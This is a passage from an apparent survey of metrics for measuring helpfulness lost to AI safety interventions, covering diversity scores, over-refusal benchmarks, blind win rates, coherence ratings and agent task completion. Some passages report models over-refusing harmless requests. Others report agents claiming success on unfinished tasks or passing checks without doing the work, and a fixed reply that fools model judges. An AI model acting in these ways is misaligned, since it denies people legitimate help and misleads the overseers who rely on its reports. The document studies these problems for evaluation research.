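| Decoding: distinct-n | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Decoding: human ratings | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Content: distinct-n | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
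| Content: sentence embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Content: human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Distinct-n follows temperature more closely than human judgments of diversity do. This is not clearly a strength, because Tevet and Berant conclude that temperature mostly affects wording. In their example of story endings at temperature 1.1, one response begins "They co-worker matter how bad the fire was". Such errors raise distinct-n by adding new words.

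The content test shows the opposite weakness. With the best possible cutoff, distinct-n sorted 67% to 77% of the sets correctly, compared with 81% to 95% for human ratings. In one prompt, the speaker asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes. One set of replies ranges from "Pretty much everything" to a question about why the speaker cares. In the other, all five replies say in different words that little happened. The second set plainly contains only one idea, but its scores are close to those of the first. With punctuation excluded, distinct-1 is 0.88 for the first set and 0.80 for the second, and distinct-2 is 1.00 and 0.93.

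The test was deliberately hard for measures based on word counts, because the crowdworkers had instructions to vary their wording in both kinds of set. But safety studies face a similar difficulty when a trained model phrases one idea in many ways. In a pilot, people gave low diversity ratings to varied but badly written sets, so Tevet and Berant told later raters to ignore quality. The later ratings are therefore evidence about variety alone.

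### Counting only the answers that are good enough

One way to avoid rewarding nonsense is to check quality first and count variety afterwards. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, call the result effective semantic diversity. In its simplest form, for a set $\mathcal{P}$ of $K$ outputs, it is

$$\mathrm{Div}(\mathcal{P}) = \frac{\big|\{S(g) : g \in \mathcal{P},\ V(g) = 1\}\big|}{K}$$

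Here $V(g)$ is 1 if output *g* is acceptable and 0 otherwise, and $S(g)$ is the meaning of *g*. The numerator is the number of different meanings among the acceptable outputs.

Suppose two models each answer the request "Name one Spanish-speaking country" six times.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Peru, Chile, Mexico, Peru, Mexico, Peru | Peru, It's Peru, Try Peru, Brazil, Blorf zint, Portugal |
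| Distinct-1 of all the answers together | 3/6 = 0.50 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| Different correct countries | 3 | 1 |
| Quality-gated score | 3/6 = 0.50 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

Distinct-1 ranks Model B first because it rewards the extra words, the two wrong countries and the nonsense. The quality-gated score ranks Model A first, as a user would.

Shypula and colleagues applied the idea to 108 open-ended programming tasks, with 32 programs per task from each model. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input, and they treated two programs as having the same meaning if they returned the same outputs. Models trained on human preferences were 2.29 standard deviations less diverse than untuned ones by embedding distance, but 1.29 standard deviations more diverse by effective semantic diversity. In creative writing, where a model judge scored both quality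 and similarity, the difference was −4.58 without the quality condition and +1.53 with it.

The reason is that preference training raised the number of acceptable outputs. Among valid programs alone, the preference-tuned models repeated themselves more than models trained only on example answers, but they produced enough additional valid programs to make up for it. So preference training can make a model's good answers more repetitive and still give users a larger number of different good answers.

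For most comparisons of programs, Shypula and colleagues use a pairwise formula that counts a valid and an invalid program as different, so failed programs can raise the diversity score. If five of ten programs fail and the other five are identical, 25 of the 45 pairs count as different, for a score of 0.56. Ten working programs of two kinds, five of each, get the same score. The simpler formula gives the first set 0.1 and the second 0.2. Their validity check is also lenient, since a program that runs may still do nothing useful.

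*NoveltyBench* defines a useful difference from the user's side. Two answers count as different only if someone who has seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names doesn't count. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,000 labelled pairs to make this decision. They then count the different answers among ten samples and combine the count with quality scores from a reward model:

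$$U = \frac{n_1 u_1 + p\, n_2 u_2 + p^2 n_3 u_3 + \dots + p^9 n_{10} u_{10}}{1 + p + p^2 + \dots + p^9}$$

The quality $u_i$ of answer *i* runs from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if the answer is new and 0 if it repeats an earlier one. The patience *p*, set at 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer, so later answers count for less.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, most of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows four of the 20 models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

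| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.04 | 2.67 |

Llama-3.2-1B gives the largest number of different answers among the 20 models but ranks fifteenth on utility because many of its answers are poor. Gemma-2-2B ranks first on utility.

The classifier is the weakest part of this measure. The paper gives the classifier's accuracy on 100 test pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another. In the user study by Jain and colleagues, the classifier's correlation with human labels was only 0.60, below that of embedding distance. The benchmark also draws each answer independently, while a real user can ask for a different one. When Zhang and colleagues asked for different answers and kept the earlier ones in the conversation, three leading models roughly matched the variety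 of eight human writers. A low score therefore means many users will get the same first answer, but a user who keeps asking may still get a good selection.

### Multiplying surprise by coherence

Both of these measures need a program, classifier or judge to decide which answers are good. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, try to use only a single untuned language model instead. They show it the responses to a prompt one after another and measure how surprising the last one is, in bits per byte of text. If the responses are alike, the earlier ones make the last one easy to predict. They average this surprise over many orderings of the responses and call it $a_n$.

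Random characters would do very well on $a_n$, because no amount of noise helps a model predict more noise. The second factor, coherence, is meant to prevent this:

$$D = C \times a_n, \qquad C = 2^{-\bar{h}}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average surprise per byte when the model sees each response alone. Text at 1 bit per byte has a coherence of 0.5, and text at 6 bits per byte has 0.016.

If the responses have nothing in common, $a_n$ is about equal to $\bar{h}$, and the score becomes $\bar{h} \times 2^{-\bar{h}}$. The score rises to a maximum of 0.53 at 1.44 bits per byte and then falls. The formula thus favours a middle level of surprise, as human readers did in the studies of text degeneration, but its peak need not match the level readers prefer.

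In tests on artificial sets, pure noise scored 0.05 or less. Scrambled text that followed a few templates was harder to catch. With Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model, it scored 0.29, above the 0.19 for coherent responses of several kinds. With the much smaller GPT-2, the scrambled text scored 0.19, correctly below the coherent responses at 0.26. On a larger collection of Tevet and Berant's sets for three-word openings, the new score sorted 85% correctly, compared with 75% for distinct-n and 90% for sentence embeddings.

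Coherence here means only that a language model assigns the text a high probability, so a fluent list of false answers could score well. Khoriaty and colleagues acknowledge that responses can be diverse by such measures and all fail at the task.

### When two entropies disagree

Even a measure of word frequencies alone depends on which words it emphasises. The Rényi entropies make this choice explicit with a number $\alpha$:

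$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log_2 \sum_w f(w)^\alpha$$

where $f(w)$ is the share of the text's words that are *w*. At $\alpha = 0$, every word that occurs counts equally, and the formula reduces to $H_0 = \log_2(\text{number of different words})$. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, it becomes the text entropy of the earlier sections. At $\alpha = 2$ it becomes collision entropy:

$$H_2 = -\log_2 \sum_w f(w)^2$$

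The sum is the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same, so common words dominate it.

$H_0$ and $H_2$ can rank two texts in opposite orders. If "the" makes up half of a text and ten other words make up 5% each, $H_0$ is $\log_2 11$, or 3.46 bits, and $H_2$ is 1.86 bits. If five words make up 20% each of a second text, both entropies are 2.32 bits. The second text has a lower $H_0$ because its vocabulary is smaller, and a higher $H_2$ because it uses its words more evenly.

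Srivastava (2026), in *Richness Is Not Evenness*, found this pattern in GPT-2 after nine rounds of training, each on text sampled from the latest version of the model. With training text sampled at temperature 1, the final model's writing had 43% fewer distinct words than the original's, and $H_0$ fell by 0.81 bits. On the same texts, $H_2$ rose by 0.94 bits, largely because "the" dropped from 4.9% of the words to 1.8%. Ordinary text entropy rose by only 0.08 bits, and distinct-2, distinct-3 and self-BLEU each changed by less than 0.03.

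Meanwhile, the model had become much worse at predicting human writing. Its perplexity on Jane Austen's *Persuasion*, which it hadn't trained on, was 3.8 times the original value. Srivastava calls this cross-perplexity because the model scores human text instead of its own. A study would have found a loss of diversity if it reported $H_0$, a gain if it reported $H_2$, and almost no change if it reported text entropy.

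Whether a measure rises or falls also depends on the training text and the sample size. As Srivastava raised the temperature of the training text, $H_2$ switched from falling to rising at about 0.96, text entropy at about 1.00, and $H_0$ at about 1.04. In samples of up to 1,000 words, the final model from the temperature-1 run used more distinct words than the original, and its loss of vocabulary appeared only in longer samples.

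A pattern similar to falling $H_0$ and rising $H_2$ also occurs in models that improve, so that combination alone does not show damage. After training on human text, $H_0$ fell by 0.64 bits and min-entropy, which depends only on the most common word, rose by 0.43, while cross-perplexity improved to 0.60 times its starting value. These experiments used small models and no human ratings. Srivastava recommends reporting several entropies at a stated text length, together with an independent measure of quality.

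### What a repaired score can support

Counting only the distinct answers that pass a quality check can show, for example, whether a model still offers as many usable story ideas in ten attempts as it did before a safety intervention. The count would also fall if the model began refusing such requests, provided the quality check rejects refusals. The result is only as reliable as that check and the rule for deciding which answers differ. The count also doesn't measure how much variety people want, and Zhang and colleagues note that some users may prefer the same car recommendation every time.

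The quality-gated score doesn't measure helpfulness in general, because many requests have only one right answer. Suppose one model names Canberra as Australia's capital ten times out of ten, and another names Canberra once and then nine different wrong cities. Both give one correct meaning among ten outputs, so both score 0.1. *NoveltyBench*'s utility formula even gives the second model a higher score, 3.0 against 2.2, if a correct answer has a quality of 10 and a wrong one the minimum of 1. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing prompts that have many good answers, and their scores are meaningful only for such prompts.

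## What should studies of safety interventions measure instead?

Most requests call for a good answer rather than a varied one. Researchers can test for good answers directly by giving the original model and the changed model the same benign requests and comparing their responses. These tests differ in cost and in the kind of damage they reveal, so the most informative studies run several.

### Tasks with checkable answers

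The easiest direct test of helpfulness is a set of ordinary tasks whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems with test cases. If the model's score drops after the safety intervention, it has become worse at those tasks, even if its text is still varied.

Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU are a common test of this kind, but they can miss damage to longer answers. Yüce and colleagues score MMLU by checking which of the four options the model gives the highest probability, so the model never has to write an answer. Suppose a model gives the right option, A, a probability of 0.6 and splits the other 0.4 among B, C and D. After unlearning, it gives the word "No" a probability of 0.99 and divides the remaining 0.01 among the four options in the old proportions. A is still the most probable option, so the exam score stays the same, although the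 model would now reply "No" to almost everything.

The length of the tested output also matters, because a model has more chances to make a mistake in a longer reply. Choosing a multiple-choice answer takes one step, while writing a 200-token reply takes 200. If a damaged model has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, about 87% of its 200-token replies will contain at least one.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards or away from six traits, including malice, flattery and helplessness, and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the coherence of the replies from 0 to 100. Strong steering made coherence collapse, but MMLU accuracy fell by no more than 0.5% for every trait except a tendency to invent facts. Scores on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell modestly, and only at steering strengths where coherence had already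 collapsed.

Perplexity was not a reliable substitute either. Izawa and colleagues calculated it by feeding the steered text back into the unsteered model. In Qwen, perplexity worsened about equally whether they strengthened a trait or suppressed it, but coherence fell much faster when they strengthened it. In Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely, though not exactly.

Different decoding methods may explain part of the gap. The researchers rated coherence on text sampled at temperature 1 but used greedy decoding for MMLU and IFEval, which can hide damage that appears when users sample.

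### Harmless requests that look harmful

Over-refusal tests use prompts that only sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes 18 types of such prompts, including words with two meanings, violent figures of speech, dark themes in fiction, and sensitive questions from professional work.

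The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that a model refuses. Two widely used test sets for measuring it are XSTest, which Kim and Kim used in their experiments, and OR-Bench. Researchers usually use a language model to judge the replies. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), for example, GPT-5.1 receives each prompt and reply and judges whether the tested model refused without good reason.

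This test can reveal damage that ordinary tasks miss entirely. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compares defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Two older defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, led to refusals on fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming tasks. On XSTest, the undefended model refused 12.2% of the prompts. Self-Reminder raised that to 20.6% and RPO to 28.3%. The paper's own defence raised it to 15.6%. (The figures fit a test of 180 prompts, so that is about six more refusals.)

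Over-refusal rates don't measure safety, because a model that answers every request has a perfect rate of 0. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measured both over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests in 21 models. On OR-Bench, over-refusal ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%. Llama-3-8B, for example, declined to make a website with "debatable content". Over-refusal had almost no correlation with harmful compliance (−0.03), so neither rate is a valid proxy for the other.

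That result comes from comparing models from different developers, who train them in different ways. It doesn't show that a developer can make a given model safer without increasing false refusals, and the results for Self-Reminder and RPO suggest that false refusals often do increase.

A model's over-refusal rate can also change noticeably with the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before the user's first message. *AOR-Bench* (2026) extends the test to models that take spoken requests, and reports over-refusal rates of 48.8% for Qwen3-Omni and 45.4% for MiMo-V2-Omni. In its tests, asking models to scrutinise requests more closely made some refuse more but had little effect on others. A study has to use the same system prompt before and after its intervention, or it may credit the intervention with a difference that the prompt caused.

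Even a low over-refusal rate doesn't show that the answers are useful, because a judge that checks only for refusals could pass "Car. Car. Car. Car", as some safety tests do.

Test sets can also become too easy. The pipeline in *Safety for Whom?* discards any prompt that the target model did not answer properly. This is reasonable for collecting training examples, but a test set built this way would leave out the prompts that the model wrongly refuses.

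### Over-refusal in the system cards of 2026

A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, published at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 measures over-refusal with single requests that are sensitive in subject but appropriate to answer. The requests cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. The card also uses a parallel set of harmful requests to measure how often the model avoids helping with them.

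Anthropic ran both tests through its programming interface (API) without a system prompt, and also with the system prompt of its consumer site, claude.ai.

| Model | Over-refusal, API | Over-refusal, claude.ai | Harmless replies, API | Harmless replies, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
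| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | Not available | 97.09% | Not available |

On the API, Fable 5.1 had the lowest over-refusal rate but also the lowest rate of harmless replies. The system prompt raised both rates for every model that had one. Neither rate alone would have shown this trade-off.

Some of the replies graded as harmful were borderline. In one, the model declined to name a drug dose but described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic graded such replies strictly, so under another rubric they might count as useful advice rather than safety failures.

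The over-refusal rates are so close to zero that the test can barely distinguish between these models. They also miss part of what users experience, because Anthropic ran the tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production. For Fable 5.1, these include classifiers, which are separate programs that block requests on risky subjects. According to the card, the classifiers will continue to block some benign requests.

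Such blocks can be common. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 to reduce false alarms. Yet Fable 5's over-refusal rate in the table is only 0.01% on the API. A study of a model has to use the first kind of test, but a study of a product has to run the harmless prompts with every filter on.

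### Blind comparison with the original model

After a safety intervention, a model can answer every harmless request and still give worse answers than before. To check for this, researchers ask a person or a judge model to compare the original and changed models' answers to the same question, without revealing which model wrote which.

Yüce and colleagues added this test to their unlearning study because, they write, repetitiveness alone "does not capture whether responses are actually useful". Their judge sees the answers labelled "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2" and rates each from 1 to 10. The instructions don't mention unlearning. The answer with the higher rating wins, and the win rate is

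$$\text{WR} = 100 \cdot \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

With 20 wins, 30 ties and 50 losses, the changed model's win rate is 35.

The table adds another of their measures to the scores described earlier. They asked each model questions it should still be able to answer, and a judge scored its replies against reference answers. The last column gives the percentage drop in this score after unlearning.

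| Benchmark and method | MMLU | Repetition score | Win rate | Loss on retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, original model | 66.6 | 546 | 50.0 | 0% |
| TOFU, JensUn | 65.3 | 236 | 11.0 | 9.6% |
| TOFU, RMU | 65.3 | 540 | 50.5 | 1.3% |
| TOFU, gradient difference | 66.1 | 545 | 48.0 | 17.3% |
| RWKU, original model | 70.1 | 529 | 50.0 | 0% |
| RWKU, negative preference optimisation | 68.1 | 543 | 33.5 | 39.1% |
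| RWKU, JensUn | 70.2 | 523 | 46.5 | 36.1% |
| RWKU, ATWU (their own method) | 70.3 | 519 | 46.0 | 22.7% |

On TOFU, RMU and JensUn have the same MMLU score, but only RMU has a normal win rate, so MMLU scores alone aren't enough to distinguish a working model from a badly damaged one.

The win rate can also miss a loss of knowledge. Gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the material to be kept, left the TOFU model close to the original on the first three measures. But the model's score fell 17% on the questions it should still have been able to answer. JensUn's loss on RWKU was more than twice as large, again with a nearly normal win rate. General instructions rarely involve facts closely related to the forgotten ones, so studies of unlearning have to test those facts specifically.

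Small differences in win rate mean little, because the published rates are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 100 comparisons per model. One method, WGA, reached 60.0 on TOFU. Yüce and colleagues don't count this as damage, because a rate above 50 could reflect a real improvement or noise in the judge's ratings. Singh and colleagues, who introduced JensUn, had argued that unlearning should keep the rate as close to 50 as possible.

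### Separate ratings for relevance, correctness and coherence

Separate ratings of correctness, relevance and coherence can show what went wrong with answers, while a win rate shows only that they became worse. If someone asks for the capital of Australia, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" is relevant and coherent but incorrect. "The capital of France is Paris" is correct and coherent but irrelevant. "Canberra of is the Australia capital" contains the right city but is incoherent.

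Bas and Novak (2025) used such ratings in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, such as typing in capital letters, deceiving users and imitating Marie Curie. For comparison, they also told Llama and GPT-4 to take on the same roles. GPT-4.1 then rated how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, and how relevant and coherent it was. Each rating came from a separate request, so an impression of one quality was less likely to influence the score for another.

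On the behaviours related to misalignment, steering did about as well as prompting Llama, with average scores of 71.3 and 69.4 out of 100 for showing the behaviour. But across all trials, steered responses were much less relevant and coherent. Their average relevance was 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompting baselines, and their average coherence was 49.3, compared with about 88. Steered models often ignored the user's question and just acted out the behaviour.

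The prompted baselines make this result more convincing. Playing a role such as a pirate may itself lead a model off topic, but the prompted models played the same roles and mostly stayed on topic. The size of the loss depends on how strongly the model is steered, since both ratings fell towards zero at the strongest settings. Bas and Novak also treated refusals as missing data. If that includes refusals by the steered model, their averages can't be used to detect over-refusal.

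Detoxification can have the same hidden drawback. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) steered a small number of a model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B at different steering strengths. A classifier scored toxicity, and GPT-4o-mini rated fluency on a three-point scale.

| Version of Llama-3-8B | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
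|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.475 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 72 heads, strength 5 | 0.323 | 14.0 | 1.28 |
| 72 heads, strength 10 | 0.011 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

The strongest setting nearly eliminated toxicity but ruined the writing. Perplexity also reflected this damage, though it did not in the Qwen experiments of Izawa and colleagues. It can therefore help detect such damage, but not reliably.

A good coherence rating doesn't guarantee that a model has kept its abilities. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered models to be honest or compassionate despite a system prompt telling them to be the opposite. They looked for settings that kept coherence at 90% or more of the level of a model with a good system prompt. At the chosen settings, the simplest method, which shifts every token by the same amount,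 still lowered Llama-3.3-70B's scores on MMLU and on two tests of open-ended answers, AlpacaEval and MT-Bench.

The models then talked to simulated users for several turns. Over ten turns with a distressed user, coherence declined under the simplest method but held steady under two methods that shift only the tokens that seem to need it. The simplest method also produced more repetition, both within and across replies. Single-question tests can't detect damage that builds up during a conversation.

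Studies should publish their rubrics, because "coherence" means something different in each of these papers. Bas and Novak define it as logical consistency and fluency. Herbster and colleagues include only fluency, structure and grammar. Izawa and colleagues' rubric also requires the reply to be free of invented facts, so steering a model to invent facts lowers its coherence score by definition. None of the three papers scores correctness separately.

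### Can researchers trust a model judge?

Most of these measures depend on a model judge, and model judges have known biases. They tend to score longer answers higher, so an intervention that makes a model wordier can raise its win rate without making its answers more helpful. They can also favour the answer shown first, which is why careful studies show each pair in both orders.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) shows that a model can get top-ranked results on automatic benchmarks without answering any of the questions. Its "null model" gives the same fixed reply to every question, yet it achieved a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

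The researchers designed the reply to fool the judges, so an ordinary safety intervention is unlikely to produce a similar one by accident. The risk is greater when training uses the judge's score as a reward. A diversity score calculated over the pooled replies would detect such a reply, as it detects a repeated refusal.

Length control is one of three main remedies. It estimates how often the judge would have preferred each model if their answers had been equally long. Suppose a model wins 45% of comparisons when the answers have similar lengths and 70% when its answer is much longer. If most of its answers are much longer, its raw win rate will be close to 70%, but its length-controlled rate will be closer to 45%. However, the method corrects only for length, and the null model's 86.5% win rate was already length-controlled.

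A judge that has a reference answer can score a model's reply by comparing the two, even if it couldn't have answered the question itself. Yüce and colleagues give the judge the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and the judge returns a score from 0 to 1. On questions the model should still be able to answer, they average the score over several rewordings of each question.

This measure is more forgiving than exact matching, which can treat a nearly perfect answer as a complete failure. Extraction strength, another of the paper's measures, gives a score of 0 to a reply that matches the reference on every token except the last. Reference answers don't help with requests such as "write me a poem", which have no correct answer.

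The third remedy is to compare the judge's ratings with human ratings. Izawa and colleagues report that the two were consistent in their study. Yüce and colleagues also checked their judge against human annotations, but they still call the judge imperfect and say its scores may depend on which model is the judge.

In the *CausalDetox* study, two people rated 60 outputs from Llama-3-8B without knowing which method had produced each one. The table gives a rough comparison of their fluency ratings with the judge's, averaged over the same three datasets. Both scales appear to run from 0 to 2.

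| Version | Judge's fluency rating | Human fluency rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| ITI, an earlier steering method | 1.34 | 1.75 |
| CausalDetox | 1.46 | 1.79 |

The judge and the human raters both ranked ITI last. The judge's scores showed no loss of fluency from CausalDetox, while the raters' scores showed a small drop of 0.1, which could be chance in a sample this size. The raters also saw the method only at a mild setting, so their ratings don't show how well the judge scores badly damaged text.

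The two people gave the same toxicity label to 87% of the outputs. But they labelled about 21% of the outputs toxic, and two raters who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree 67% of the time.

A second judging method is a weaker check if it uses the same judge as the first. Herbster and colleagues had their judge score replies one at a time and also choose between pairs of them, and both methods ranked the steering strengths in the same order. This agreement shows that the ranking didn't depend on the scoring format, but any bias in the judge would affect both methods. They also used text embeddings, instead of a judge, to compare the replies with those of a well-behaved model, which is a more independent check.

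On this evidence, a judge can detect large losses, such as a fall in coherence from 88 to 49, but detecting small differences requires reference answers or human raters.

### Task completion for agents

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The natural measure of its usefulness is how often it completes its tasks. To measure this, a program sets up a computer environment with a definite goal, lets the agent work, and then inspects the result. The program inspects the result because an agent can report success on a task it hasn't completed.

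Small drops in reliability compound over long tasks. An agent that succeeds at each of 20 steps 99% of the time finishes 82% of its tasks. If an intervention lowers its success rate at each step to 97%, the agent finishes only 54%. A test with single questions would show a drop of two points, which researchers could easily dismiss as noise.

Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards, so the two offer a rare comparison. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post that takes the figure from Anthropic's results, attributes this loss, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, to cybersecurity safeguards. The loss is about one task in 20, far more than the same model's 0% over-refusal rate would suggest.

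Evaluators have to decide how to count a task that a safeguard blocks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains how this problem arose with the earlier Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the blocked prompts, and evaluators had to search the logs to find out which prompts those were. The API returned a refusal unless the evaluator had arranged for Opus 4.8 to take over.

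How an evaluator counts blocked tasks can change the result. Suppose safeguards block 8 of 100 tasks, the main model completes 70 of the other 92, and a weaker model completes 4 of the 8 blocked tasks. The score is 70% if blocked tasks count as failures, 74% if the weaker model's work counts, and 76% if blocked tasks are excluded. The last figure describes the main model's ability, but it leaves out the helpfulness lost to the safeguards, which a safety study needs to measure.

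Task completion is also an imperfect measure. An agent may pass the final check without doing the work, so Anthropic uses a separate grader to look for this in one of its agent tests. The final check can also miss harm done along the way, such as deleting a file the user needed. When agents fail a task, researchers still have to read some of the transcripts to learn whether they refused, lost track of the goal or made an error.

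### Matching the measure to the damage

Each measure misses something, so researchers should choose measures that would detect the damage their intervention could plausibly cause. For instance, they should test unlearning with questions about neighbouring facts, and refusal training with harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

| Damage | Measure that detects it | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
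| Loops and broken text | Repetition score as an alarm, then a coherence rating | Fluent errors |
| Lost knowledge or skill | Tasks with checkable answers | Poor open-ended writing, especially if the tasks are multiple-choice |
| Lost facts close to the forgotten ones | Questions about retained material, graded against reference answers | Damage in areas without questions |
| Refusal of harmless requests | XSTest, OR-Bench and similar sets, alongside harmful requests | Useless answers that aren't refusals |
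| Harmless requests blocked by a filter | The same sets, run on the full product | Whether the model or the filter is at fault, unless researchers also test the model alone |
| Answers that ignore the question | Relevance rating | Relevant but false answers |
| Generally worse answers | Blind comparison with the original model | The cause, and losses on rare subjects |
| Decline over a long conversation | Ratings at each turn | Problems that appear only in longer conversations |
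| Fewer useful alternatives | Number of different answers that pass a quality check | Loss of accuracy on questions with one right answer |
| Failure partway through a long task | Task completion, with blocked tasks counted as failures | Harmful side effects and tricks that satisfy the check |

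## How can a study test whether its proxy is valid?

Direct tests of helpfulness can be too slow to run on every version of a model. A researcher tuning an unlearning method might try 200 combinations of learning rate and training length, and could filter them with a statistic that is quick to compute. To check this filter, the researcher needs to compare it with direct ratings and test it on answers of known usefulness. The result applies only to the kinds of model, intervention and prompt tested.

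### Control texts

A study can start by scoring texts whose usefulness is not in doubt. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) damage good text in a known way and fail a metric if the damaged texts don't score worse on average than the originals. They extend the rule to degrees of damage, so a text with 20% cut off should score below one with 10% cut off.

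The table applies this idea to the question "How do I boil an egg?" Each reply has 15 words, so length can't affect the comparison.

| Control | Reply | Distinct-1 | Normalised text entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | Put the egg in boiling water for eight minutes, then cool it in cold water | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Shuffled | Water in the cool boiling minutes put egg then for cold eight it water in | 0.87 | 0.93 |
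| Confident but wrong | Put the egg in boiling water for eight seconds, then cool it in cold water | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Answer to another question | To unblock a sink, pour very hot water down the drain and wait ten minutes | 1 | 1 |
| Rambling | Well, eggs are lovely, many people enjoy breakfast, and mornings vary with weather, season, mood | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal | Sorry, but I can't help with that request, so please ask me about something else | 1 | 1 |
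| Loop | Put the egg in the egg in the egg in the egg in the egg | 0.27 | 0.47 |

A valid proxy would rank the good answer first. Both statistics rank it below three useless replies, equal to two more, and above only the loop.

A test needs many prompts, but a program can make most of the controls by shuffling words or pairing each prompt with the answer to the next one. The study can report how often the good answer scores higher than the control for each type of control. Averaging over all the types could hide a complete failure on one of them, such as refusals.

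Different statistics fail on different controls. He et al. built nonsense passages by joining random picks from the ten most common four-token runs in Wikipedia text. GPT-2 Large gave real paragraphs a perplexity of 25.6 and the nonsense 4.5, so perplexity wrongly ranked the nonsense as better. A repetition score caught the problem, because the share of repeated runs rose from 2% in the real paragraphs to 54% in the nonsense.

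A study should also run the same test on the judge that supplies the helpfulness ratings. UniEval, an automatic grader of summaries, gave real summaries an average score of 0.864 but gave 0.905 to a fixed sentence stating that the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant.

Another useful control is a null test like the one in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), which compares two samples of answers from the same model. Any difference between the samples is noise, so a study shouldn't read much into a difference of that size between two models.

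### Correlation at each strength

Control texts are extreme cases, so a metric can get too much credit for scoring them correctly. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022) criticises the usual tests of summarisation metrics for counting every pair of systems, including "easy" pairs that are far apart in quality.

In a safety study, the easy pairs come from interventions strong enough to break the model. The next table gives invented numbers for four answers at each of three intervention strengths, with helpfulness judged from 0 to 10.

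| Strength | Token entropy of the four answers | Judged helpfulness of the same answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.92, 0.89, 0.92, 0.91 | 9, 8, 7, 6 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.90, 0.91, 0.88, 0.91 | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 0 |
| Strong (collapsed) | 0.20, 0.24, 0.24, 0.20 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| All twelve answers | | | 0.95 |

The overall correlation of 0.95 looks like excellent evidence for the proxy. But it comes almost entirely from the gap between the collapsed setting and the other two. Among the eight answers from the working settings, the correlation is only 0.15, and within each setting it is zero. (Four answers are far too few for a real estimate.)

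*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) reports that across 22 English–German machine translation systems, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. Without the two outliers, one of them an extremely poor system, the correlation was −0.01.

They identify outliers by a rule that the outliers themselves barely affect. For human scores *s*, they compute

$$z = \frac{s - \mathrm{median}(s)}{1.483 \times \mathrm{median}\,|s - \mathrm{median}(s)|}$$

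and remove systems for which *z* is above 2.5 or below −2.5. The rule uses only the human scores, because a system that people and the metric rate very differently is important evidence about the metric.

Removing outliers can also make a metric look better than it is. On Gujarati–English, removing one outlier raised YiSi-2's correlation from −0.57 to 0.82, so Mathur and colleagues warn against reporting only the higher figure. A safety study should likewise report the correlation with its collapsed settings, to show whether the proxy detects collapse, and without them, to show whether it can rank working models.

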